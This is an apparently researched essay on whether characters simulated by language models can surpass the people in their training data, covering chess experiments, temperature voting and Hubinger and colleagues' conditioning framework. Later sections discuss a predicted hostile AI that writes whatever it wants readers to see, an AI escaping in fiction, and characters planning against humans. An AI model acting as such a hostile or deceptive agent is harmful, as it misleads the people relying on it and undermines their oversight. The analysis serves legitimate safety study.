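When Patel suggested that next-token prediction can only match human performance, Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough network what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. He said the network would get that insight from data about ordinary people. To predict text well, he argued, it must understand what produced the text, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. It could then work out how someone with a new combination of characteristics would behave, even someone with far greater mental ability than anyone alive. He expected this to work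 "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Dearnaley similarly thinks a model might extrapolate somewhat beyond the smartest writers.

The last step is the doubtful one. A network can easily predict that a greater mathematician would prove a conjecture, but it can't write out the proof unless it can find one. A prompt can only bring out ability the predictor already has. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to think a predictor could have superhuman ability, and Sutskever's gives a way to prompt for it, so the case for superhuman characters needs both.

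Even then, the superhuman answer would have to be the most probable continuation of the prompt. People wrote the passages in the training text that are attributed to superhuman geniuses, and a better predictor might be better at inferring that the author is an ordinary person.

In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever suggested that poor generalisation might help explain why models do better on tests than in real use. He was talking about models that had also gone through reward training, and he did not withdraw his earlier claim. But a network that generalises poorly from the people in its data is unlikely to simulate someone far more capable than them well. It is more likely to succeed with a character who combines one person's patience with another's knowledge of medicine, because its data already demonstrates both.

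## The view that pooling many sources beats each of them

A character could also outperform everyone in the training data without being smarter than any of them. People know different things and make different mistakes, so a model that combined the best of what they wrote would do better than each writer alone. This requires less of the model than extrapolating to a kind of mind that no person has had. Researchers have tested the idea directly on small models.

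### Five mechanisms

Cunningham derives five ways in which a model that only imitates people could outperform them. For each way, the table gives the highest of his four standards that the model could reach. Super-strong means doing as well as whoever is best on each question.

| Mechanism | Why the model could do better | Highest standard within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It gives one steady answer where people's answers scatter | Medium, and strong if the errors cancel well |
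| Specialisation | It answers each question like the people who write about that subject | Strong |
| Interpolation | It combines facts that no single person has | Super-strong |
| Tacit knowledge | It can exploit judgements that people make but can't explain | Super-strong |
| Priors | It finds patterns that people overlook | Super-strong |

Noise is the simplest case. People disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently on another day. A model that always gave the average answer would meet the medium standard by definition. It would also meet the weak standard, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. It would beat the best person only if people's errors largely cancelled out, as in the second version of the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo.

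Because people tend to write about what they know, the most likely answer to a question about water is roughly what a hydrologist would write, and the most likely answer about insects is what an entomologist would write. In one of Cunningham's examples, a children's radiologist labels scans of children and a veterinary radiologist labels scans of animals. A network trained on both sets of labels could beat either radiologist across all the scans. Specialisation could at best equal the super-strong bar, because some specialist would already have given each of the model's answers.

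Cunningham uses a small piece of algebra to show that interpolation can go further. The same algebra describes a dial controlled by three switches. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the dial's reading when it is up and subtracts the same amount when it is down. The amounts are 5, 2 and 1, but nobody knows them.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Reading | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
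| up | up | up | 8 | both observers |
| up | down | up | 4 | first observer |
| up | up | down | 6 | second observer |
| up | down | down | 2 | nobody |

The first observer knows that lowering switch 2 reduces the reading by 4, and the second knows that lowering switch 3 reduces it by 2. Neither can work out the last row alone, but a model trained on both records can, because 8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

This depends on the switches' effects adding up, and on the observers recording only what they have seen. Cunningham conjectures that if both also wrote down guesses for every other setting, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. Suppose each observer divides a combined effect equally between the switches they can't tell apart. The first then believes the amounts are 3, 2 and 3, and the second believes they are 3.5, 3.5 and 1. The averages are 3.25, 2.75 and 2, which give predictions of −1.5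 for the last row and 2.5 for the second. The first observer saw 4 in the second row, so the model would now do worse than that observer on a row the observer had seen.

Cunningham said he had not yet found a clear example of a question that a language model can answer accurately and no person can. A model might translate between two languages when no living person speaks both, but he did not know of a confirmed case. GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. He inferred that it could answer questions that no Catalan speaker could, which is doubtful because Catalan speakers also read other languages.

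Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but can't put into words. Many people can tell that a speech is persuasive but couldn't write one. A network that predicts their verdicts has learned the knowledge behind them, and a program could then search thousands of speeches for the one the network predicts people will find most persuasive. As evidence, Cunningham cites a model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he notes that the human writers may not have been trying to please the same raters. Searching and training on ratings both go beyond imitation, so a character would not get this advantage just because a base model was producing its words.

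### Two ways to ask about Venus

A prior is an assumption that a learner brings to the data, so two learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same records. A machine's prior may sometimes fit the world better than a person's. Cunningham points to research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas predicted better than experts, including clinicians judging from a few measurements. He has no clear case of a language model doing this, so he offers a hypothetical one.

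Suppose the training text includes a long series of astronomical observations with a pattern that no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks, "where will Venus be on June the 16th?", the best prediction of the reply is what an astronomer would say, including any error in the astronomer's theory. If the user instead writes "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" and lets the model finish the sentence, the best prediction is what an observer would have recorded, which depends on where Venus really was. A network that had learned the unnoticed pattern would therefore use it only for the second prompt.

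The second prompt avoids the astronomer's limits by replacing the astronomer with someone who looked at the sky and wrote down what was there, which takes no theory. The model's skill therefore appears in the record rather than in anyone's reasoning. To find the pattern, a user would have to collect many such predictions and work it out from them.

Asking for a story set in the future is a similar way to get a forecast. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, tested this on events of 2022 with two versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. (This is Scott Cunningham, not the Tom Cunningham of the five mechanisms.) In some prompts they asked for a prediction directly, and in others for a story in which characters looked back on what had happened. The stories made GPT-4's forecasts significantly more accurate.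 But *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that a later group of models did better when asked directly.

Neither result tests the Venus idea cleanly. Developers had tuned the models to be assistants, which may have made them more or less likely to give a definite answer to a direct question. A story is also a poor substitute for an observation log, because novelists don't have to predict the future accurately.

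Tom Cunningham has since put more weight on training models against the real world as a route to superhuman performance, because he thinks such models can extend human knowledge. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), he writes that models trained with human judgement as the standard of truth "rarely exhibit superhuman performance" and are mainly useful for sharing what people already know.

### Lowering the temperature as a vote

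Noise reduction is the mechanism with the clearest mathematics. A perfect imitator that samples at its learned probabilities only matches the average score of its sources, but Zhang and colleagues prove that a lower temperature can make it score higher than the best of them. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that players in some chess position find the best move 40% of the time and play each of six worse moves 10% of the time. At T = 1, the model also finds the best move 40% of the time. At T = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each 0.1 becomes 0.01. The probability of the best move is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.06), or about 73%. As T approaches zero, it rises toward 100%.

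This amounts to a vote, because the model learns the average of the sources' probabilities, and its most likely move is the one with the most support among them. That move can be right even if every source usually gets it wrong. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time, but otherwise one makes blunder A and the other makes blunder B. Each player's most likely move is a blunder, but in the average the best move has 40% and each blunder has only 30%. At a low enough temperature, the model nearly always plays the best move.

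Zhang and colleagues prove two special cases. In one, a single source is always right except when it picks an answer at random. Lowering the temperature removes the random picks, so the model outperforms its source. In the other, each source knows a different field and guesses at random everywhere else. With five such sources, fields of equal size and ten possible answers to each question, every source scores 28%, because it knows a fifth of the answers and correctly guesses a tenth of the rest. Averaged across the sources, the right answer to any question has a probability of 28% and each wrong answer has 8%, so a model that always chooses the most likely answer would score 100%.

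The improvement makes the model less like its sources. Real players rated 1000 make careless mistakes, so a character who never makes them is not an accurate simulation of such a player. The improvement therefore doesn't refute Dearnaley's claim that a more accurate simulation is no smarter than its subject. But a user who wants good moves has no reason to insist on an accurate simulation.

Voting also works less well on long texts, because sampling at low temperature favors the most popular token at each step rather than the most popular complete answer. Suppose ten people are asked to name the capital of Australia. Four write only "Canberra", while six begin with "The capital is" and continue with Sydney, Melbourne or Perth, two votes each. Canberra is the most popular answer, but the most popular first word is "The", and every answer that starts with "The" is wrong.

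### Mistakes that people share

The vote fails in a more basic way when one mistake is more common than the right answer. If the chess position were changed so that 40% of players fell for a tempting capture, 20% found the best move and the rest spread evenly over five other moves, the vote would pick the capture. The table compares the two positions.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes: best move | Shared mistake: best move | Shared mistake: tempting capture |
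|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 17% | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At T = 1, the model sometimes avoids the trap by luck. As T approaches zero, it always falls in.

Adding voters doesn't remove the errors they share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for majority votes between a right and a wrong answer. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If one question in ten involves a popular misconception of this kind, the majority will get those questions wrong even with a million voters. Weaker links between voters also reduce the benefit of adding more. If γ measures how strongly their votes move together, n voters are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. With γ = 0.1, a hundred voters are equivalent to about nine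 independent ones, and no number of voters is equivalent to more than ten.

Voting among language models shows how much shared errors can limit the benefit of pooling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are probably more alike than those of the people who wrote it.

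The Maia chess networks in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) learned from players at different rating levels, and they predicted human blunders better than versions of the engine Leela did. Blunders therefore aren't purely random, and some positions must lead many players to make the same one, though that doesn't mean the blunder is usually the most popular move. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that a Maia network trained to play at about the 1100 level had a rating of 1487 in fast games on the website Lichess. A model that avoided its sources' scattered mistakes would show a gap like this, but a single online rating is not a controlled test.

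### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran a more careful test. They took human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained separate networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than commercial models have. The training data contained only the written moves and result of each game, with no ratings, board images or statement of the rules. To estimate each network's rating, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

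At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The first network was therefore rated up to 500 points above the best player it had learned from. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead can expect about 95% of the points in a match. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its data at any temperature.

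Most of the gain came from a few positions. The researchers took positions from 100 games that the first network had played at low temperature, and used Stockfish to estimate the network's chance of winning after the moves it would have made at other temperatures. The average rose from 37.8% at T = 1 to just under 40% at T = 0.001, with gains of over five percentage points in some positions. The network chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. We would expect this if weak players often play sensibly but ruin their games with an occasional blunder. The network would still probably lose more often than not against Stockfish's lowest level.

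Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of diversity for the third network's failure. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random slips. If so, averaging the moves of weak players produces better play, but averaging those of stronger players does not. To check their explanation, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. Moves were most varied in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

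The measurement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. It covers only openings and some endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. It also measures how much players differ rather than how much their mistakes differ. A network this small, playing without being given the board position, may also be unable to get far beyond 1500 whatever games it is trained on. Training much larger networks on the same three sets of games would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

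Mixing people of unequal skill may also make them harder to learn from. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) examined robot controllers that learn by copying human operators. On one task, a training set drawn half from better operators and half from worse ones required 13% more demonstrations than expected from the value of each group's data alone. This result concerns how much data a controller needs and doesn't show whether it can beat its operators.

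The chess networks may also depend on familiar positions, since a vote among human players offers little guidance in a position that no human would reach. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested whether an adversary could choose move sequences that exposed flaws in what chess models had learned about the rules. Models trained on large sets of human games had seemed surprisingly sound, but when games opened with random legal moves, as no human game would, the tests indicated that the models had not learned the true rules.

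Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text, because the study did not compare the two.

They add that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, because people worried about superintelligence might cite the work. The chess result supports this reading, since the vote could favour good moves only if players in the data made them often enough. A group of opponents could also choose its moves by vote. But a character that avoided everyone's careless mistakes could still be formidable in a long plan, like the twenty-step one considered earlier.

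### Three kinds of transcendence in an invented world

Chess data can't show exactly what each player knew. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, therefore built a fictional world in which they controlled what each source knew. They took a network of about 54,500 facts linking about 25,000 people, places and other entities, based on the public database Wikidata, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. They then created simulated sources, each of which believed some of the true facts and some false ones, and had them write short encyclopedia-style paragraphs. A language model trained on these paragraphs had to complete sentences about the facts.

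The researchers distinguish skill denoising, which is the vote described above, from skill selection and skill generalisation. In one test, each of 100 sources had the right belief about only 20% of the facts. The model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly when it always chose its most likely answer, but stayed close to 20% at T = 1. For a typical fact, about 20 sources had the right answer and the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. The researchers created this spread by drawing each source's errors independently, so the result shows how much a vote can achieve under favourable conditions.

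Selection is Cunningham's specialisation. It doesn't need a low temperature, because it relies on the right people writing about each subject. Abreu and colleagues prove that with two sources, a and b, the model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here rₐ and r_b are the sources' scores on a question, and gₐ and g_b are the chances that each source wrote the answer. In words, the source that is better on a question must also tend to be the one that answers it.

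This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the earlier example of ten questions, A alone knows five answers, B alone knows four, and both know one. If the source who knows the answer writes 55% of the replies, the condition holds, but the model scores 5.95 (9 × 0.55 + 1), just below A's 6. At 60%, it scores 6.4 and beats both. At a low enough temperature, the model would answer nearly all ten correctly even at 55%, because the right answer would always be the more common one.

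To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each source uneven knowledge of them. They also varied how closely sources kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, a source wrote nothing about subjects it had no knowledge of. At the loosest setting tested, it wrote down a fifth of the facts it came across in those subjects. The model was more accurate when sources kept more closely to what they knew. With enough sources, its accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each source knew only 1% of the facts.

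People on the internet don't reliably stick to subjects they know, but a developer who knows who wrote each answer can do some of the work of selecting the more expert ones. *REALM* (2026) presents a training method that estimates each annotator's expertise using only the record of who gave each answer, without anyone grading the answers. It treats every answer as a blend of the best answer and a random guess. That assumption fits careless annotators better than annotators who share a misconception.

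Generalisation is the most ambitious kind, because no single source has enough information to answer the question. In an example from Abreu and colleagues, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and the head of government of Galadron Abyss is Morrathis Voidstrider. If one source has only the first fact and another has only the second, neither is enough to work out who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that each combined two facts from the same source. They then tested it on two-step questions that required combining facts from different sources.

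| Method | Correct answers to questions that no source could answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline using simple shortcuts | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| More varied wording of the single facts | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts but had trouble combining them. Abreu and colleagues give a reason to expect it to learn this. Memorising two-step facts takes one entry per fact, whereas looking up two single facts in turn takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed amount of storage for the extra step. A learner biased toward the most compact method would therefore switch to combining facts once there were enough two-step examples. With 80,000 examples and only about 54,500 single facts, the switch should have happened unless the fixed amount was large. The score of 34% suggests that this bias is weak in real networks.

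Writing out the intermediate step helped much more. The model first named Galadron Abyss and then its head of government. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because some source could have answered each half. The result also fits Sutskever's observation that models reason better when they can think out loud. A character that writes out its reasoning can therefore reach conclusions that none of its sources could have reached alone, although anyone who had read both sources' paragraphs could have done the same. The researchers say that their three categories do not cover skill discovery, and none of their experiments required the model to find a fact or method that was missing from all the sources.

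## The view that a character is as able as the author the model infers

Unlike a lower temperature, a prompt can improve a character without making the model less faithful to its sources, because it can change whose writing the model has to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases a strategy for using powerful models safely on this idea. It treats a prompt as evidence about the world. The model infers what situation would have produced the text so far, including what kind of writer wrote it, and continues as that writer would. On this view, a character is as able as its inferred author, provided the model is able enough to predict what that author would write.

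### A prompt as evidence about its author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a text that promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, but to continue the text well, a model has to predict what else someone who believes it would believe. The same reasoning applies to ability. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists, which was a reasonable prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they added "ARC Technical Report", after an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a solution. Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether this was the best attempt the model could make.

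The inference follows Bayes' rule. The probability of each possible author is proportional to how much that kind of author writes, multiplied by the chance that they would write the given text. In an example with invented numbers, suppose that of every 1,000 mathematical proofs in the training data, average researchers wrote 989, the best researchers wrote 10 and a strong AI wrote 1. The prompt is the top of a journal page that reliably describes the proof below it. The first table gives the chance that a proof by each author would fit the description.

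| Proof that the prompt describes | Average researcher | Best researchers | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves a routine result | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Had eluded specialists for years | 0.01% | 20% | 50% |
| Settles a famous problem within a week | 0% | 0.01% | 10% |

For the second proof, the three products are about 0.1 (989 × 0.0001), 2 (10 × 0.2) and 0.5 (1 × 0.5). They add up to 2.6, so the probability that one of the best researchers wrote the proof is 2 / 2.6, or 77%. The second table gives the results for all three proofs.

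| Proof that the prompt describes | Average researcher | Best researchers | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves a routine result | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Had eluded specialists for years | 4% | 77% | 19% |
| Settles a famous problem within a week | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Asking for a better proof changes the author the model infers from the average researcher to the best researchers and then to the AI. But this inference only determines whose proof the model should predict, and the model still has to find that proof.

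The example also assumes that the description is true. If the prompt is only a title claiming to settle a famous problem, the author may be a crank. Suppose cranks added one text for every 1,000, and half of their texts had titles like this. There would then be an 83% chance that the author is a crank and a 17% chance that it is the AI, so a user who asked for the best proof would probably get a very poor one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that are harder to explain away, such as detailed reviews from other sources. Developers could also label every training document with its real date and web address, so that users could specify a reliable site.

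A model that predicts present-day text will also fail to show an ability it has if nobody alive could plausibly do the task, because it will predict that nobody does it. A user might try to get around this by dating the text in 2050. Hubinger and colleagues found that a GPT-3.5 model often judged news articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgements were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it dated 2100. The researchers concluded, with little confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

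These examples qualify a bolder claim from janus's work on simulators. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) restates it as the hypothesis that a predictor can simulate agents pursuing any objective with "any degree of optimality". Even if that is true of some ideal predictor, a user still needs a prompt whose most likely explanation is a highly capable agent.

### The elicitation frontier

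Hubinger and colleagues advise users to stay on what they call the capability elicitation frontier, which means asking for exactly the best work that the model can do. They expect this to get harder as models improve. Ordinary prompts are enough while a model can do no more than a median person, because a person is the most likely author of ordinary work. Between that level and "max human", the most that any conceivable person or group could do, users need carefully chosen prompts to keep a human author more likely than an AI. Above "max human", no human author is plausible, and the researchers know of no safe way to get such work by conditioning alone.

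Asking for too much can add risk without improving the answer. In the invented example, suppose that the model can write the proof that eluded specialists but can't settle the famous problem. Asking it for the famous proof gets the user nothing better, but raises the probability that the author is an AI from 19% to 99%. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predicted AI might be hostile, in which case the model would write whatever it predicted such an AI would want people to read. Even a poor imitation could do harm. They compare it to a human researcher trying as hard as possible to act like a malicious superintelligence, whose advice nobody should take.

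They also consider a worst case in which a hostile AI already exists and can fake any observation. Let p be the probability that the model gives to such an AI, and q the probability that the events in the prompt would happen without one. Then

P(hostile AI | prompt) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If p is one in 1,000, a prompt with a q of one in ten raises the probability of a hostile AI to only 1%. A q of one in 1,000 raises it to 50%, and a q of one in 100,000 raises it to 99%. The danger therefore starts when the prompt is about as improbable as the AI. The formula somewhat overstates the danger because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, no AI would know exactly which observations to fake.

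One suggested way to find the frontier is to list prompts from most to least plausible, measure the quality of the work each produces, and stop when it no longer improves. This is practical for proofs and programs but much harder for long-range plans, because a user who can't tell a brilliant plan from a good one won't know when to stop. Another method is to train a model to predict a score before it writes each output, so that a user can ask for an exact score. However, a careless user could ask for a score far above any in the training data.

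The argument that asking for too much adds no ability seems right, but the claim that it adds danger is more speculative. That claim depends on the model weighing improbable explanations roughly as Bayes' rule would, which Hubinger and colleagues support mainly by reasoning about an idealised predictor.

### Five years of research from one prompt

A model that predicts only human authors could still be very capable. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that users could get such a model to do any task that a group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They describe the results as slightly superhuman.

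The extra ability comes from predicting a long process. A user might describe a researcher starting a project and then ask for the report written a year later. To predict the report, the model has to work out what the researcher would have learned in between. If it succeeds, the user gets a year's research without waiting a year. Even a model of one ordinary researcher could be useful. People do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so the user could specify in the prompt that the researcher is rested and in a good mood, and reuse that prompt for as many days as the work needs.

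This is compatible with the proof that a perfect imitator only averages its sources. If each day of a researcher's life counts as a separate source, choosing the good days raises the average. A year of only good days would be better than any year the researcher has had, though no single day in it would be unusual.

Hubinger and colleagues say there is no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate certain people to exceed their ability, whereas a predictor might produce work that no person in its data could have done if the prompt implies that a more capable person exists. If the imitated people are everyone on the internet, the two are trained the same way and differ in what the network learns. A network that has learned how sleep, time and good colleagues affect research can predict the research that would result from a combination of them that never occurred, while one that has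 learned only what researchers' papers look like will produce a paper that looks right.

A convincing report also needs results, and a model that hasn't found any can only make them up. Hubinger and colleagues think writing out the reasoning helps, because it makes the author more likely to be a good reasoner and gives the model more computation. But people break problems into parts that suit people, and a model that copies them may end up with parts it handles badly. They call this a serious problem overall.

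A user also can't simply feed each year's results into a prompt for the next. A year of research that appears overnight is much less probable than one that takes a year, so each round makes an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to run many short simulations side by side, but this doesn't help when each step depends on the one before. To make longer simulations safer, they consider prompts that describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or in which some AI safety researchers have survived a nuclear war. People in such a world could work for years without anyone building a powerful AI.

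They set a higher limit on ability than Dearnaley sets for a base model. Dearnaley ties ability to the groups of people who wrote the training text, while they allow any group that could conceivably exist. A group with the right specialist for every question could meet Cunningham's super-strong standard. In a conflict with humans, a character at this level would already have plans that would take a top team years to make, while its opponents would have to spend those years planning.

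### Geniuses in fiction

Writers have imagined minds far more capable than their own. In a thriller, a superintelligent AI might predict that a guard will leave a door unlocked at 3 a.m., and the guard does so because the author needs the AI to escape. Although the text depicts superhuman foresight, it demonstrates only a plan that the author could think of, in a world where the author decides what happens.

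A predictor can learn from many such stories how writers portray brilliant minds, and that a genius's plan tends to succeed if the plot requires it. Neither lesson helps it devise a plan that would work outside a story, and the second could do harm, because "the guard had forgotten the lock" is a good prediction in a thriller but a poor one in a security report. If a program carried out the character's plan in the real world and fed the results back into the text, the plan could not rely on an author to make the guard forget.

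Extravagant praise in a prompt can therefore backfire. In the 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo imagines telling a model that a character called Jane has an IQ of 9000. No truthful narrator would write this, so the author is most likely a fiction writer, and fictional characters described as intelligent often make stupid mistakes. Nardo takes this point from Yudkowsky and quotes his complaint that popular fiction conveys intelligence by saying that a character speaks a dozen languages or by having them beat a supposed grandmaster at chess. Hubinger and colleagues see a similar risk in the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which might suit an April Fools' Day post as well as a serious book.

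Literary critics distinguish the real author of a text from the author the text implies. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) applies this distinction to language models. A predictor, like a reader who has never met the author, knows only the implied one. If a novelist includes a page from a genius's laboratory notebook, the page implies a scientist, but the science is only as good as the novelist could make it. A weak predictor might continue the page with more impressive-sounding jargon, while a stronger one might notice the mistakes and infer that a novelist wrote it. Neither continuation is better science, and improving the predictor doesn't give the character a real scientist's ability.

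A fictional character can show some ability that its author couldn't show in person, because the author can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, and can ask experts for help. A character that a model learns from such text might be quicker and wittier in conversation than any novelist. But a detective novelist works backwards from a known answer, which doesn't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

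### When the likeliest author is an AI

Real AI systems are different because their output shows whatever ability they have. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely exceptional people, but by 2022 they were almost certainly computers, so the best continuation of the same description now contains stronger moves.

The ceiling on a character's ability can also move while the prompt stays the same. In the invented example, suppose the AI's share of the proofs grows from 1 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, at the expense of the average researchers. The probability that the AI wrote the proof that had eluded specialists then rises from 19% to 96%. A prompt that used to lead the model to infer one of the best researchers would now lead it to infer an AI, and the user might not notice.

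Hubinger and colleagues saw an early sign that a model may take its own text as evidence of an AI author. A GPT-3.5 model ended a short essay on the future of AI by stating that its author was an AI. When they asked for the author's name at the start of the same essay, the model gave "Sophia". They also note that developers had tuned this model to be an assistant, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

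A predictor could also infer from a text's style that an AI wrote it. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared texts by people and by ChatGPT across several kinds of writing and found that ChatGPT has a recognisable style, including a preference for nouns over verbs. So a model can infer "AI" as a distinct kind of author, though not necessarily an able one. If it infers from a prompt's bland style that the author is a mediocre chatbot, it should continue with mediocre work. A large amount of such text in the training data could lower its characters' ability on ordinary requests.

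How much AI-generated text raises the limit on a character's ability depends on which abilities the text demonstrates. Millions of games played by chess engines demonstrate superhuman chess, and a network can learn from them directly, but no text yet shows a superhuman plan for taking over a country. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model could infer a superintelligent author without having seen one, because such an author would be the best explanation for a sufficiently improbable achievement. But the model would then have to predict what that author would write next, and would have the same difficulty extrapolating that Dearnaley describes.

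The model might also infer that it is the author itself. Any continuation is then a correct prediction, because the model is predicting its own writing. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a fault that makes a model's output hard to control. It also means that the character is limited only by the model's own ability, rather than by a human author's.

Developers could try to limit characters to human ability by removing AI-written text from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be reliable. If the filter missed some AI text, the data would no longer teach the model that humans write everything it has to predict. A capable AI could also influence what people write.

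### Whether models represent authors so cleanly

This view assumes that a network can infer who is writing. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia to show that it can. A third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of statements, a third from authors who believed another set, and a third from authors who believed both. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who wrote them. A simple statistical test on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, no reader could do better, because one in sixteen of the authors who believe both sets would, by chance, draw their first five statements from only one and appear to believe only that set.

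Andreas also made the network write as a chosen type of author. When he set its starting state to the average for articles by the first type, it produced text of that type 89% of the time.

Evidence from real text is more mixed. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of what the network wrote. But a reviewer's attitude is much simpler than a mathematician's ability. Andreas also quotes a self-contradictory passage from a 2022 model that no coherent author would write. Its narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but then recalls that her mother always made it for her as a child. He says the experiments reveal narrow slices of belief and intention, not a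 general representation of the writer.

Hubinger and colleagues themselves reject the idea that a model simulates one author at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts text well must also represent much of the world. The inferred author is then shorthand for the model's guess about a whole situation, and that guess may be right about the style and subject of the text but wrong about the writer's ability.

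Prompts that describe a better author sometimes improve a model's answers. In one test that Andreas reports, attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share that were truthful from 38% to 58%. But prompts that describe a weaker author can fail to bring a model down to that author's level. Models that Balog and Bakken told to answer as Norwegian schoolchildren far outscored real schoolchildren. Those models had gone through reward training, and Marks and colleagues' persona selection model gives a related account of how that training affects characters. If a model can outperform a child it has been told to play, it might also outperform a human expert. An inferred human author would then limit a character much less than Hubinger and colleagues need it to.

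## How well language models predict and know compared with people

A character can't be more capable than the predictor that produces it, so the dispute depends first on how good predictors already are. Predicting text leaves room for superhuman skill, but that would hardly matter yet if predictors were still worse at it than people. The evidence suggests that they passed ordinary people years ago. Their record at predicting events and experiments is more mixed.

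### Guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the same collection of web text. In the first experiment, 60 people used a game website that showed them part of a web page, and they guessed the next token. After each guess they saw the correct token and guessed the one after it. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3, also did better than every player.

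Training rewards good probabilities rather than good first guesses, so the researchers also estimated people's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 4 bits gives a perplexity of 16, which means being as unsure, on average, as when choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens these models use, so the researchers showed 54 people the start of a text and two candidates for the next token. One was the real token and the other came from the small version of GPT-2. The participants estimated how likely each was to be the real one.

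Comparisons like these are enough because the probabilities of all the tokens must sum to one. If r(x) is how likely a person thinks token x is, relative to the real token y, then the person's probability for y is

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x)

The sum includes y itself, for which r is 1. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and someone thinks one wrong token is half as likely as the right one and the other is a quarter as likely. That person gives the right token a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. Since the researchers couldn't ask about 50,000 tokens, they asked about roughly ten for each text and weighted the answers to represent the rest. People did worse than small models on this measure too.

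The perplexity estimate is less reliable than the count of correct guesses. Players had to choose from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Loss also penalizes misplaced confidence, so a player who knew what came next but was careless with percentages would get a bad score.

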